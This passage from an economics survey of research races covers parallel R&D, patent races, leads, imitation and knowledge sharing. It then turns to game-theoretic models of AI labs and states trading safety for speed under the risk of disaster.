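The equivalence also covers only how much contestants spend, not the value of what they produce. Two lobbyists competing for a subsidy of 100 may spend 25 each and produce nothing of value. Two labs in Fullerton and McAfee's tournament would spend the same amounts, but the sponsor would get the best of their 50 attempts. High dissipation is therefore stronger evidence of waste in lobbying than in research.

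### How much extra attempts are worth

The value of another attempt depends on how widely results vary. For exponential draws, the expected best of $n$ is the average of a single draw multiplied by

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

The fourth attempt adds a quarter of the average, and the tenth adds a tenth. The table compares this case with three others in which a single draw also averages 1.

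| Spread of results | Best of 1 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| Heavy tail | 1.00 | 2.31 | 4.19 |

In the first two rows, every value in the range is equally likely. In the last row, extreme results are more common. The minimum there is one third, and for any value above it, the chance of a result at least twice that value is about 35% of the chance of a result at least that value.

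Commercial results seem closer to the bottom of the table. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that in samples of innovations, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of total profits.

A lab that makes more attempts from the same budget has less to spend on each. Suppose the average result of an attempt is the square root of its cost and the total budget is 100. A single attempt that uses the whole budget then averages 10. If results are exponential, the best of four attempts costing 25 each averages 10.4, and the best of ten costing 10 each averages 9.3. These averages are 11.6 and 13.3 with the heavy tail, and 5.3 and 3.4 with the narrowest spread. In the exponential case, splitting the money four ways hardly improves the best result, although the same split halved the expected wait for a single breakthrough.

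All these gains depend on the draws being independent. Labs that train on similar data or buy the same chips may have good and bad luck together. If half of each exponential result comes from luck that all labs share, the best of ten attempts is on average 1.96 times the mean result, rather than 2.93. If all the luck is shared, ten attempts do no better than one.

### Parallel projects and duplicated ones

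Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied how many competing designs the US Air Force should pay for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended parallel projects most strongly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

In a 1961 article, Nelson gave an example that Scherer retells. Building and testing a prototype fighter aircraft costs \$10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another \$50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another \$100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish one of the best. The averages are:

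| Prototypes built at once | Cost | Time | Cost if each month of delay costs \$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$90.0 million | 58.0 months | \$148.0 million |
| 2 | \$88.0 million | 50.8 months | \$138.8 million |
| 3 | \$90.8 million | 46.5 months | \$137.3 million |
| 4 | \$96.5 million | 43.9 months | \$140.4 million |

A second prototype costs \$10 million but saves both time and money overall, because it often avoids an expensive design. A third is worth building only because delay is costly. Each extra prototype saves less time than the one before, so adding prototypes also has diminishing returns.

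Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force tests up to three in turn and stops at the first good one, the average cost falls to \$80.4 million but the time rises to 65.7 months. This is better than building two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about \$0.5 million. A sponsor can also run several projects at once and start more if they fail. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance overall. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period and, if none succeeds, 7 in the next, rising to 17 in the sixth.

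The atomic bomb programme is a famous case of parallel research. According to Scherer, the US authorities initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, although they expected each to cost about \$100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, centrifuge separation was among the most promising, but the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. A programme that had backed only the method that looked best at the time could easily have lost a year or more.

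Parallel projects are much less useful if they fail together. If two of Nelson's prototypes always turned out equally good or bad, the second would add \$10 million to the cost and save no time.

Rivals may well choose similar approaches. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note that many approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, as are many in applied research, though less so. When everyone can see which approach looks best, each lab has a reason to choose it, even if the public would benefit from more variety.

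Labs can duplicate each other's work even when they choose independently. Scherer compares research projects to darts thrown at random at a board with 100 squares, each with a different payoff. Out of 100 throws, about 36 land on a square that an earlier dart has hit, and these add nothing. If the throwers favour the same part of the board, more darts land on squares that have already been hit.

Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being a dead end. Four labs, each with a budget of 25 and a hazard rate of 0.25, have a 58% chance of a breakthrough within two years if they try different approaches, and 43% if they all try the same one. One lab with the whole budget of 100 has a 32% chance. Four labs sharing an approach still do better than one because each has an independent chance of making it work if the approach is viable. An average arrival date isn't useful here because the breakthrough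 may never come.

If labs with the same approach also share their luck in making it work, they count as one lab. Suppose no approach is a dead end and four labs have a budget of 25 each. They take 4 years on average if they all use the same approach, 2 years if they use two distinct approaches, and 1 year if they use four. A single project with the whole budget would also take 2 years. In this example, an analyst who counts labs instead of distinct approaches could predict an average of 1 year when the correct figure is 4.

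## Allowing for leads, imitation and shared findings

In the models of arrival dates so far, no lab is ever ahead, but real labs can lead or trail, and they watch one another's results. A lab that learns it is six months behind may speed up, give up or copy the leader, and the leader may work harder or ease off once it knows it is ahead.

### A race in two stages

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, worked out how two labs behave when a technology takes several stages and each lab can see which stage the other has reached. Suppose the first lab to complete two stages wins a prize of 100, a lab that spends $x$ a year completes its current stage at a hazard rate of $\sqrt{x/50}$, and neither lab discounts the future. The hazard rates in the table are Vickers's, and the times follow from them.

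| Stages left for labs A and B | Hazard rate of A | Hazard rate of B | Average years until someone wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 3.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 1.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 4.7 |

With these costs, a lab's hazard rate equals its gain from completing its current stage divided by the prize, which is 100 here. At the start, each lab expects a payoff of 26. When lab A completes a stage, its expected payoff rises to 62 and lab B's falls to 8. A would gain another 38 by finishing. B would gain only 25 by completing a stage, because that would bring it level with A, at an expected payoff of 33. A therefore works harder than B, and slightly harder than it did at the start. It wins about 80% of the time.

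If B catches up, each lab stands to gain 67 from the next success. Each then spends 22 a year, up from 7 for the leader and 3 for the laggard, and the race usually ends within months.

The bottom row comes from a three-stage race in which one lab has pulled two stages ahead. The leader has only one stage left, yet the technology takes longer to arrive than when both labs have two stages left. The leader is almost certain to win, so neither lab has much reason to spend. The size of this slowdown depends on the assumption that the labs are perfectly patient, because a lab that wanted its prize sooner would keep working even without a rival.

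Vickers also solved a tug-of-war model, in which the winner is the first lab to get a set number of stages ahead. With a one-stage lead, the leader works as hard as when the labs are level, and the laggard works half as hard. With a two-stage lead, the leader works half as hard as when the labs are level, and the laggard an eighth as hard. The laggard never stops research entirely in either model, because under square-root returns the first small amount of research costs almost nothing.

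### When a small lead ends the race

Firms that are behind quit when research requires a minimum outlay. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can then be decisive. In their simplest model, a firm either pays for a research programme of fixed size or leaves the race for good, and its hazard rate rises with experience.

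For example, suppose the prize is 100, the programme costs 20 a year, and a firm's hazard rate rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit of about 21. Two firms that started together and both stayed to the end would each expect to lose 6. If one firm had a month's head start, its rival should leave at once, even though the rival would have a 49% chance of winning if both stayed in.

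After about four months, a firm has enough experience to break even by staying to the end, whatever its rival does. The leader reaches that point first, while the laggard would still lose money by continuing. The laggard would then have to leave, and everything it had spent would be wasted. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard can't hope to outlast the leader.

This argument fails if the firm that is behind can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore add a preliminary discovery that either firm might make first. A firm with less experience may then compete, because making that discovery first, by luck, could put it ahead and drive the other firm out.

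Delayed information has a similar effect. In another of their models, a firm can take one step per period, or two at a higher cost, and it sees its rival's latest move only in the next period. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15.

- If the firms are level with four steps left, both take two steps each period. They finish together after two periods, toss a coin for the prize, and expect a profit of 20 each.
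- If the leader has three steps left and the laggard four, both randomise. The laggard quits 89% of the time. The leader takes the cheap single step 43% of the time, so the laggard draws level in about one case in twenty.
- If the laggard is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader takes one step at a time.

A firm with four steps left finishes in two periods if its rival is level and in four if its rival is well behind. The extra speed is expensive, since the level firms spend 60 between them and a secure leader spends 20. The sooner firms learn of each other's moves, the smaller the lead that makes the trailing firm drop out, until both stay in the race only if they are exactly level.

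Steps or months are not always the right measure of a lead. Vickers describes joint work with Christopher Harris on races without luck, in which being "far enough ahead" also depends on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A lab that is behind in time but does research much more cheaply may in effect be the leader. Positions may also be secret, as in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, where stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead firms to disclose their innovations sooner.

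### When the leader already has a product

A firm that sells the current technology may have more to gain from the next one than a newcomer, or less. Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that it has more. Suppose the incumbent would earn 100 if it won the next patent and kept its monopoly. If a newcomer won, the two would share the market, the newcomer earning 40 and the incumbent 30. The incumbent would pay up to 70 for the patent and the newcomer only 40. With several incumbents this advantage can disappear, because each would rather let another incumbent pay to keep the newcomer out.

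Reinganum replied in 1983 that the answer can reverse when the date of the discovery is uncertain. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning money from its old product, and its own success would end that income just as a rival's would. Economists call this the replacement effect.

In Lee and Wilde's race from the previous section, two identical labs competing for a prize of 400 each spent 51.7 a year. Suppose one of them already earns 20 a year from a product that the discovery will make worthless. The effect cuts that lab's spending to 42.8 a year and its rival's to 50.0, and raises the average wait for the discovery from 1.39 to 1.47 years.

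Gilbert and Newbery replied, according to Vickers, that the order in which firms move, not uncertainty, explains the different results. Vickers concludes that no assumption about the order is entirely satisfactory when firms commit to their research once and for all. For an analyst, it probably matters more whether the new product would replace the incumbent's existing sales or only threaten to create a rival.

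### Step-by-step innovation and the inverted U

In most industries, firms run one race after another. Philippe Aghion and co-authors used a model of such repeated races in 2005 to argue that innovation is fastest at an intermediate level of competition, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U. In their model, innovation goes step by step, so a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead.

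Tougher competition lowers the profits of firms that are level with each other. Level firms therefore have more to gain by moving ahead, but a laggard has less to gain by catching up.

In a simple version, two firms are either level or one step apart, with the same research costs as in Vickers's race. A leader earns 50 a year and a laggard nothing, and the discount rate is 5%. Anyone can freely use technology two steps old, so a leader has no reason to extend its lead. The table shows how many times a year the frontier advances in the long run. Each column assumes a different rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without any research of its own.

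| Yearly profit of each firm when level | No copying | Copying rate of 0.3 a year | Copying rate of 0.6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (weak competition) | 0.357 | 0.376 | 0.363 |
| 12.5 | 0.337 | 0.386 | 0.412 |
| 0 (strong competition) | 0.317 | 0.378 | 0.432 |

Stronger competition slows the frontier when copying is impossible and speeds it up when copying is easy. In between, progress first speeds up and then slows down as competition strengthens. Without copying, going from weak to strong competition raises the hazard rate of a firm that is level with its rival from 0.66 to 0.95, but lowers a laggard's from 0.49 to 0.38. The firms are then level only 17% of the time instead of 27%, which slows the frontier because it moves only when they are level. Easy copying brings them level more often, so the desire to escape competition matters more.

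Copying also makes a lead less valuable. Under weak competition, a copying rate of 0.6 cuts a level firm's hazard rate from 0.66 to 0.31. The frontier still moves slightly faster than without copying, because the firms are level more than twice as often.

These results depend on leaders resting while they are ahead. In Vickers's model, the leader and the laggard can both bid for each patent in a sequence. If the firms compete fiercely on price, the leader wins every patent and extends its lead. If they compete less fiercely, as in a Cournot market, and each innovation is modest, the laggard can win each time, so the lead keeps switching between the firms.

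### How sharing changes the measure of progress

Copying and sharing also change which measure of progress is relevant. Let $s$ be the fraction of each rival's progress that a lab can add to its own. The most advanced technology available to any lab is then

$$Y=y_{\text{best}}+s\,(y_{\text{total}}-y_{\text{best}}).$$

With no sharing ($s=0$), the frontier is the best lab's progress, and under similar conditions the best lab is the best-funded one. With full sharing ($s=1$), the frontier is the labs' combined progress. In the earlier example, two labs that spent 9 and 1 reached 3 and 1, while two that spent 5 each reached about 2.2. The equal industry has the higher frontier only when sharing exceeds 62%. This assumes that the labs' findings don't overlap.

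So far the labs' effort is fixed. But a lab whose findings help its rivals gains less from making them. Suppose $n$ labs divide a fixed prize in proportion to the technology each can use. Lab $i$'s share is

$$\frac{s}{1+(n-1)s}+\frac{1-s}{1+(n-1)s}\times\frac{y_i}{y_{\text{total}}}.$$

The lab receives the first term even if it does nothing. With two labs and half of all findings shared, each lab is sure of a third of the prize, and they compete only for the remaining third. For a prize of 100 and square-root returns, each cuts its spending from 12.5 to 4.2. The table shows the frontier after the labs have adjusted their spending.

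| Fraction shared, *s* | 2 labs | 4 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With two labs, any sharing lowers the frontier. With ten, moderate sharing raises it by about two thirds, because each lab can use the findings of nine others. Two labs do better than ten without sharing, but worse when half of all findings are shared. Near-complete sharing is bad in every column because labs have almost nothing left to compete for. The loss would be smaller if the prize grew with the frontier, as it does in an expanding market.

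The value of a lead also depends on how long rivals take to copy the finding. Suppose a lead brings in an extra 40 a year and the discount rate is 10%. The lead is worth 400 if it lasts forever, 36 if rivals take a year on average to copy it, and 13 if they take four months on average.

Cheap imitation can make firms wait for someone else to go first. Billette de Villemeur finds that this happens when demand is volatile and growing fast, and recommends that patent law keep the cost of imitation above some minimum in such markets.

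### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A leader might also share knowledge to persuade a laggard to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states pursuing "transformative AI". This breakthrough is an unknown distance away, and reaching it greatly benefits one state and harms the other. Research along the way brings smaller benefits but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

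Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently.

Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between leader and laggard. If the smaller benefits are low, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those benefits are higher, the laggard would always rather race than get nothing, and the pact may hold only when the gap is moderate. In one of their examples, it holds when the gap is two discoveries. When the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

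Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When the penalty for losing in this example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader never offers one because it is no longer worried enough about losing.

Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing works. While the laggard is idle, the gap grows, and eventually the leader could stop paying without restarting the race. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to stop. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

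The pact doesn't always require reliable inspection. Stafford and Trager find that it survives in some cases when the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research, and in others when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. They don't test both kinds of secrecy together, which is probably more realistic.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have them. But other causes, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally, also contributed, and some of the studies they cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also differs from their model because the leaders already had the bomb.

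Under the pact, the frontier advances only as fast as the leader can move it alone. In the example, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the leader needs 25 periods on average. If the laggard kept racing, it could shorten this wait only by overtaking the leader. But a state in this model either does research or doesn't, so the leader can't ease off when its rival stops. In Vickers's model the leader would ease off, and a pact might then delay the technology by much more.

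### Leads and copying in AI

Arbel and Tokson give several examples of how quickly AI findings spread. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, without explaining its methods. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The release of o1 had helped competitors by showing them that the approach worked.

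Labs can also train a model on a rival model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese labs did this with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

The calculation above suggests that being first would be worth very little in itself if every lead lasted only four months. But o1 and R1 are only one pair of models, and their release dates don't show that R1 was as good as o1. Arbel and Tokson also concede that leads in some technologies last for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a lead depends on huge investment and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. A lab's lead in computing power may resemble these cases more than its lead in algorithms does.

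An analyst should measure two intervals separately. One is how long a model stays in first place, which shows how closely matched the leading labs are. The other is how long an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, takes to match it. If first place changes hands often but open-weight models lag far behind, the race is close and the lead is worth winning, so the contest models in this section predict a fast pace. If open-weight models catch up within weeks, the leading labs have less reason to spend, although more labs can build on the result.

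Copying closes a gap only if it works faster than the forces that widen it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs with different levels of AI. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI. Suppose that copying alone would close the gaps in quality and in use at 20% a year each, halving them in about three and a half years. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps still widen whenever the product of the two feedback rates exceeds 0.04 (0.2 times 0.2). The gaps would therefore close with feedback rates of 0.1 each but widen with rates of 0.9 each, which Sytsma uses in one scenario.

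Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The gaps eventually closed in about 20% of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

These percentages are not forecasts, and they could change greatly if Sytsma assumed a narrower range for the direct effect of better AI on its own improvement. That effect was positive in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, and the assumed range alone makes it positive in about five eighths of all runs. The blocs also follow fixed rules instead of choosing their effort, so the model leaves out the possibility that a leader eases off, which would help close the gap, or that a laggard gives up, which would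 widen it.

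## Adding the risk of disaster

In the models so far, a lab that moves faster risks only its own money. If the technology is dangerous, moving faster could also cause a disaster that ruins both the lab and its rivals. The labs' interests then no longer conflict entirely, because they may all prefer that nobody builds the technology too soon. Whether they act on that preference depends on whose carelessness causes the disaster, how dangerous they think the technology is, and how quickly they notice what their rivals do.

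### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives each team a capability $c$ and lets it choose a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Only the winner's safety level matters, because the other teams never finish.

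In this model, effort doesn't reduce a team's payoff, and teams gain speed by giving up safety. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by $0.01/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut costs it 0.01. The gain and the loss are equal when

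$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. A larger $\mu$ makes the race safer because teams then differ more in capability, so cutting safety is less likely to change the winner. An extra team makes the race more dangerous because a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team wins less often when it has more rivals.

If every team can see every capability, only the two most capable teams affect the outcome. Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to $s-\Delta$, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $(1-e)s$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile if $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a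 safety of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

In a third case, where each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines a related question with human players.

The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when $\mu$ is 2, from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

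| Teams | Enmity, *e* | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column, but an extra team can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With $\mu=4$ and $e=0.5$, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. With ten, it rises to 34%, because even fairly capable teams cut safety.

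Teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information and consider it their most surprising result. Once teams know their own capability, though, learning everyone else's can reduce the danger. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$, it lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

### When public information is dangerous

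Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest scorer always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption for two states that want a dangerous military technology. It keeps the same payoffs but uses the difference form of contest to decide the winner, where each state's score is its capability minus its safety and $m$ measures decisiveness.

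In these models, the race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive. If a small lead hardly changes the odds of winning, a state gains little by cutting safety. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply.

The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when $m$ reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. At lower values, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than leaving each state to know only its own. This is because luck weakens the incentive to cut safety most for states that know they are level, since a small cut no longer guarantees victory.

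The examples offered for the model come from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Open information might have prevented that race. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they sped up. These examples support the claim that information changes how fast rivals move, but they provide little evidence about safety, which is what the model predicts.

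Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. If safety depends equally on both states and enmity is at its maximum, each state chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's safety counts, at least when neither knows its own capability. A state's caution then slows it just as much but provides only half of the safety.

### More competitors and a fixed pool of resources

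In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety uses no resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous once it arrives.

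A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose two labs have 60 units of compute each. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the compute that goes to speed, its chance of a safe result is its safety compute divided by 60, and losers get nothing either way. A lab that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by about $(1-1/n)$%, which is more when it has more rivals. In equilibrium, each lab therefore gives speed the fraction

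$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

of its compute. The table compares two ways of going from two labs to four.

| | Compute for speed, all labs | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs with 60 units each | 40 | 33% |
| Four labs with 30 units each | 51 | 71% |
| Four labs with 60 units each | 103 | 43% |

As with the arrival date, the effect of adding labs depends on where their compute comes from. Dividing the same 120 units among four labs more than doubles the risk, partly because each lab then has too little compute to do much safety work. If the new labs bring their own compute, the risk rises much less, but the compute devoted to speed rises more.

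Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for firms, yet they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so if the others are racing, it may as well try to win.

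For example, suppose that winning safely is worth 100, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster no matter who builds it. A firm that builds AGI expects $0.4\times100-0.6\times100=-20$. If its only rival is racing, however, the firm expects −60 if it stays out and −40 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

### When more competitors make the race safer

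The earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), models a contest in which two competitors are the worst case and adding more makes everyone more careful. Each of $N$ players chooses its boldness, $x$, which is higher the fewer restrictions it places on its technology. A bolder technology is stronger in a Tullock contest for a prize, with exponent $\alpha$. But if any player's boldness passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe occurs and every player loses 1, so the risk depends only on the boldest player.

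All players end up equally bold, because a player more careful than the boldest could improve its odds of winning by matching it, without adding to the risk. The player that values the prize most sets this shared level of boldness, so persuading the others to care more about safety changes nothing. Maximum boldness is always one equilibrium, since restraint by one player is pointless if the rest show none. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

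If the prize is worth $\pi$, a player that is 1% bolder gains about

$$0.01\times\alpha\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\pi$$

from better odds. This gain shrinks as $N$ rises above 2, as it did in the ordinary Tullock contest. The loss from a catastrophe hardly shrinks at all, because it consists mostly of the player's own ruin, which is just as bad with ten players as with two.

The table shows the chance of a catastrophe when the risk is proportional to the boldest player's boldness and $\pi$ is 0.1, which means players fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want the prize.

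| Players | Moderately decisive contest (*α* = 3) | Very decisive contest (*α* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% |

For ten players, Polborn's formula gives much lower figures, 2.6% and 21%. But the formula requires only that a tiny change in boldness brings no gain. In the very decisive contest, a player facing nine others at the formula's level of boldness would do better to be 5% bolder, so that level isn't an equilibrium. The figures in the table also meet the condition that larger changes bring no gain. Extra competitors still reduce the risk in this example, though less than the formula implies.

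Several assumptions account for the difference between this result and the others:

- In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so a team with many rivals expects to cause little of the danger. In Polborn's, a player that becomes bolder than the rest raises the risk whether it wins or not.
- Polborn's result requires that a catastrophe cost each player at least as much as the prize is worth. If the prize is worth four times as much and $\alpha$ is 3, the chance of a catastrophe is 50% with two players and 53% with three.
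- Boldness uses up no resources, so a new player takes nothing away from the others' safety work.
- All players face the same threshold. Ten players that stop at the same point are no more dangerous than one.

The last assumption is probably the hardest to accept for AI. If each lab had an independent chance of an accident, ten labs at 3.4% each would have a combined risk of about 29%, while two at 6.7% would have about 13%. A common threshold makes sense if the danger lies in the technology itself and every lab builds much the same thing, but less so if accidents come from one lab's bad training run or poor security.

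Gan instead assumes that each lab counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, and finds that labs race harder when there are more of them.

### How far two firms push the frontier

In all of these models, the competitors choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, two firms instead watch each other, and each decides when to stop for good. The disaster hazard depends on the frontier and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has already built, but a disaster would end both firms' income permanently.

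A firm therefore wants to stop when the hazard rate exceeds the proportional gain from advancing. In the score contest, this gain is $\beta+\gamma/2$ when the firms are level.

This rule gives an upper bound on the frontier. At the bound, a firm would stop even if it knew that its rival had stopped and that it could pull ahead by continuing. So if one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too. Both firms know this, so neither has to fear that the other will continue alone, and the frontier does not pass the bound in any equilibrium.

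The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions, a firm has at least as much reason to continue when its rival has made progress, so the last firm to stop always reaches at least this point.

The table shows the results for the score contest with $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=1$. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows at a rate of 0.4.

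| | Frontier | Hazard rate at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point for the firms | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Both firms would prefer to stop together at 1.0, because beyond that point the prize no longer grows enough to offset the risk. But if one firm stopped there, the other would gain by continuing alone. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these values, both firms continue to the upper bound. Competition more than triples the chance of disaster, even though each firm sees everything the other does and knows the other is rational.

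Making the contest more decisive raises the upper bound. It can also lower the lower bound, because a firm that is far ahead in a very decisive contest has little left to win.

### When firms are slow to notice a rival's stop

The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If firms instead find out after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and it remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices.

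In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's income grows at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and falls at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1. The hazard rate is constant at 1, so a race that never stopped would end in disaster after one unit of time on average. If the firms could see each other perfectly, both would stop immediately.

With delayed detection, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, which is 15 times as long as the race would last on average. Stopping first is worthwhile despite the delay because a safe future is worth so much more than a short race that even a small chance of reaching it justifies the risk.

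When detection is faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping. But each would rather stop second, so they may keep going for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some further conditions, the frontier overshoots the upper bound by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### When firms doubt that a rival will ever stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival is reckless and would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "crazy" type. Keep the same example, with an average detection delay of 2 units. Their formulas give three ranges for the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational:

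- Below about 9%, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at the start, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
- Above 17%, two rational firms might still race to disaster, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. At a probability of 50%, it is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that a firm has little to lose by stopping. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm believes its rival is more than about 38% likely to be rational. So labs that consider the technology less dangerous need more trust in each other before any of them will stop.

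Faster detection can do harm when trust is low. If two firms plan to stop at the same time, either could keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Quick detection shortens the wait for confirmation, so both may prefer to wait, and then neither stops. At a trust level of about 8%, cutting the average detection delay from 2.5 units to 1 removes the equilibrium in which rational firms stop together. Cutting it below about 0.6 makes it worthwhile for a firm to stop first, so both can stop without having to do so at the same time.

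### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

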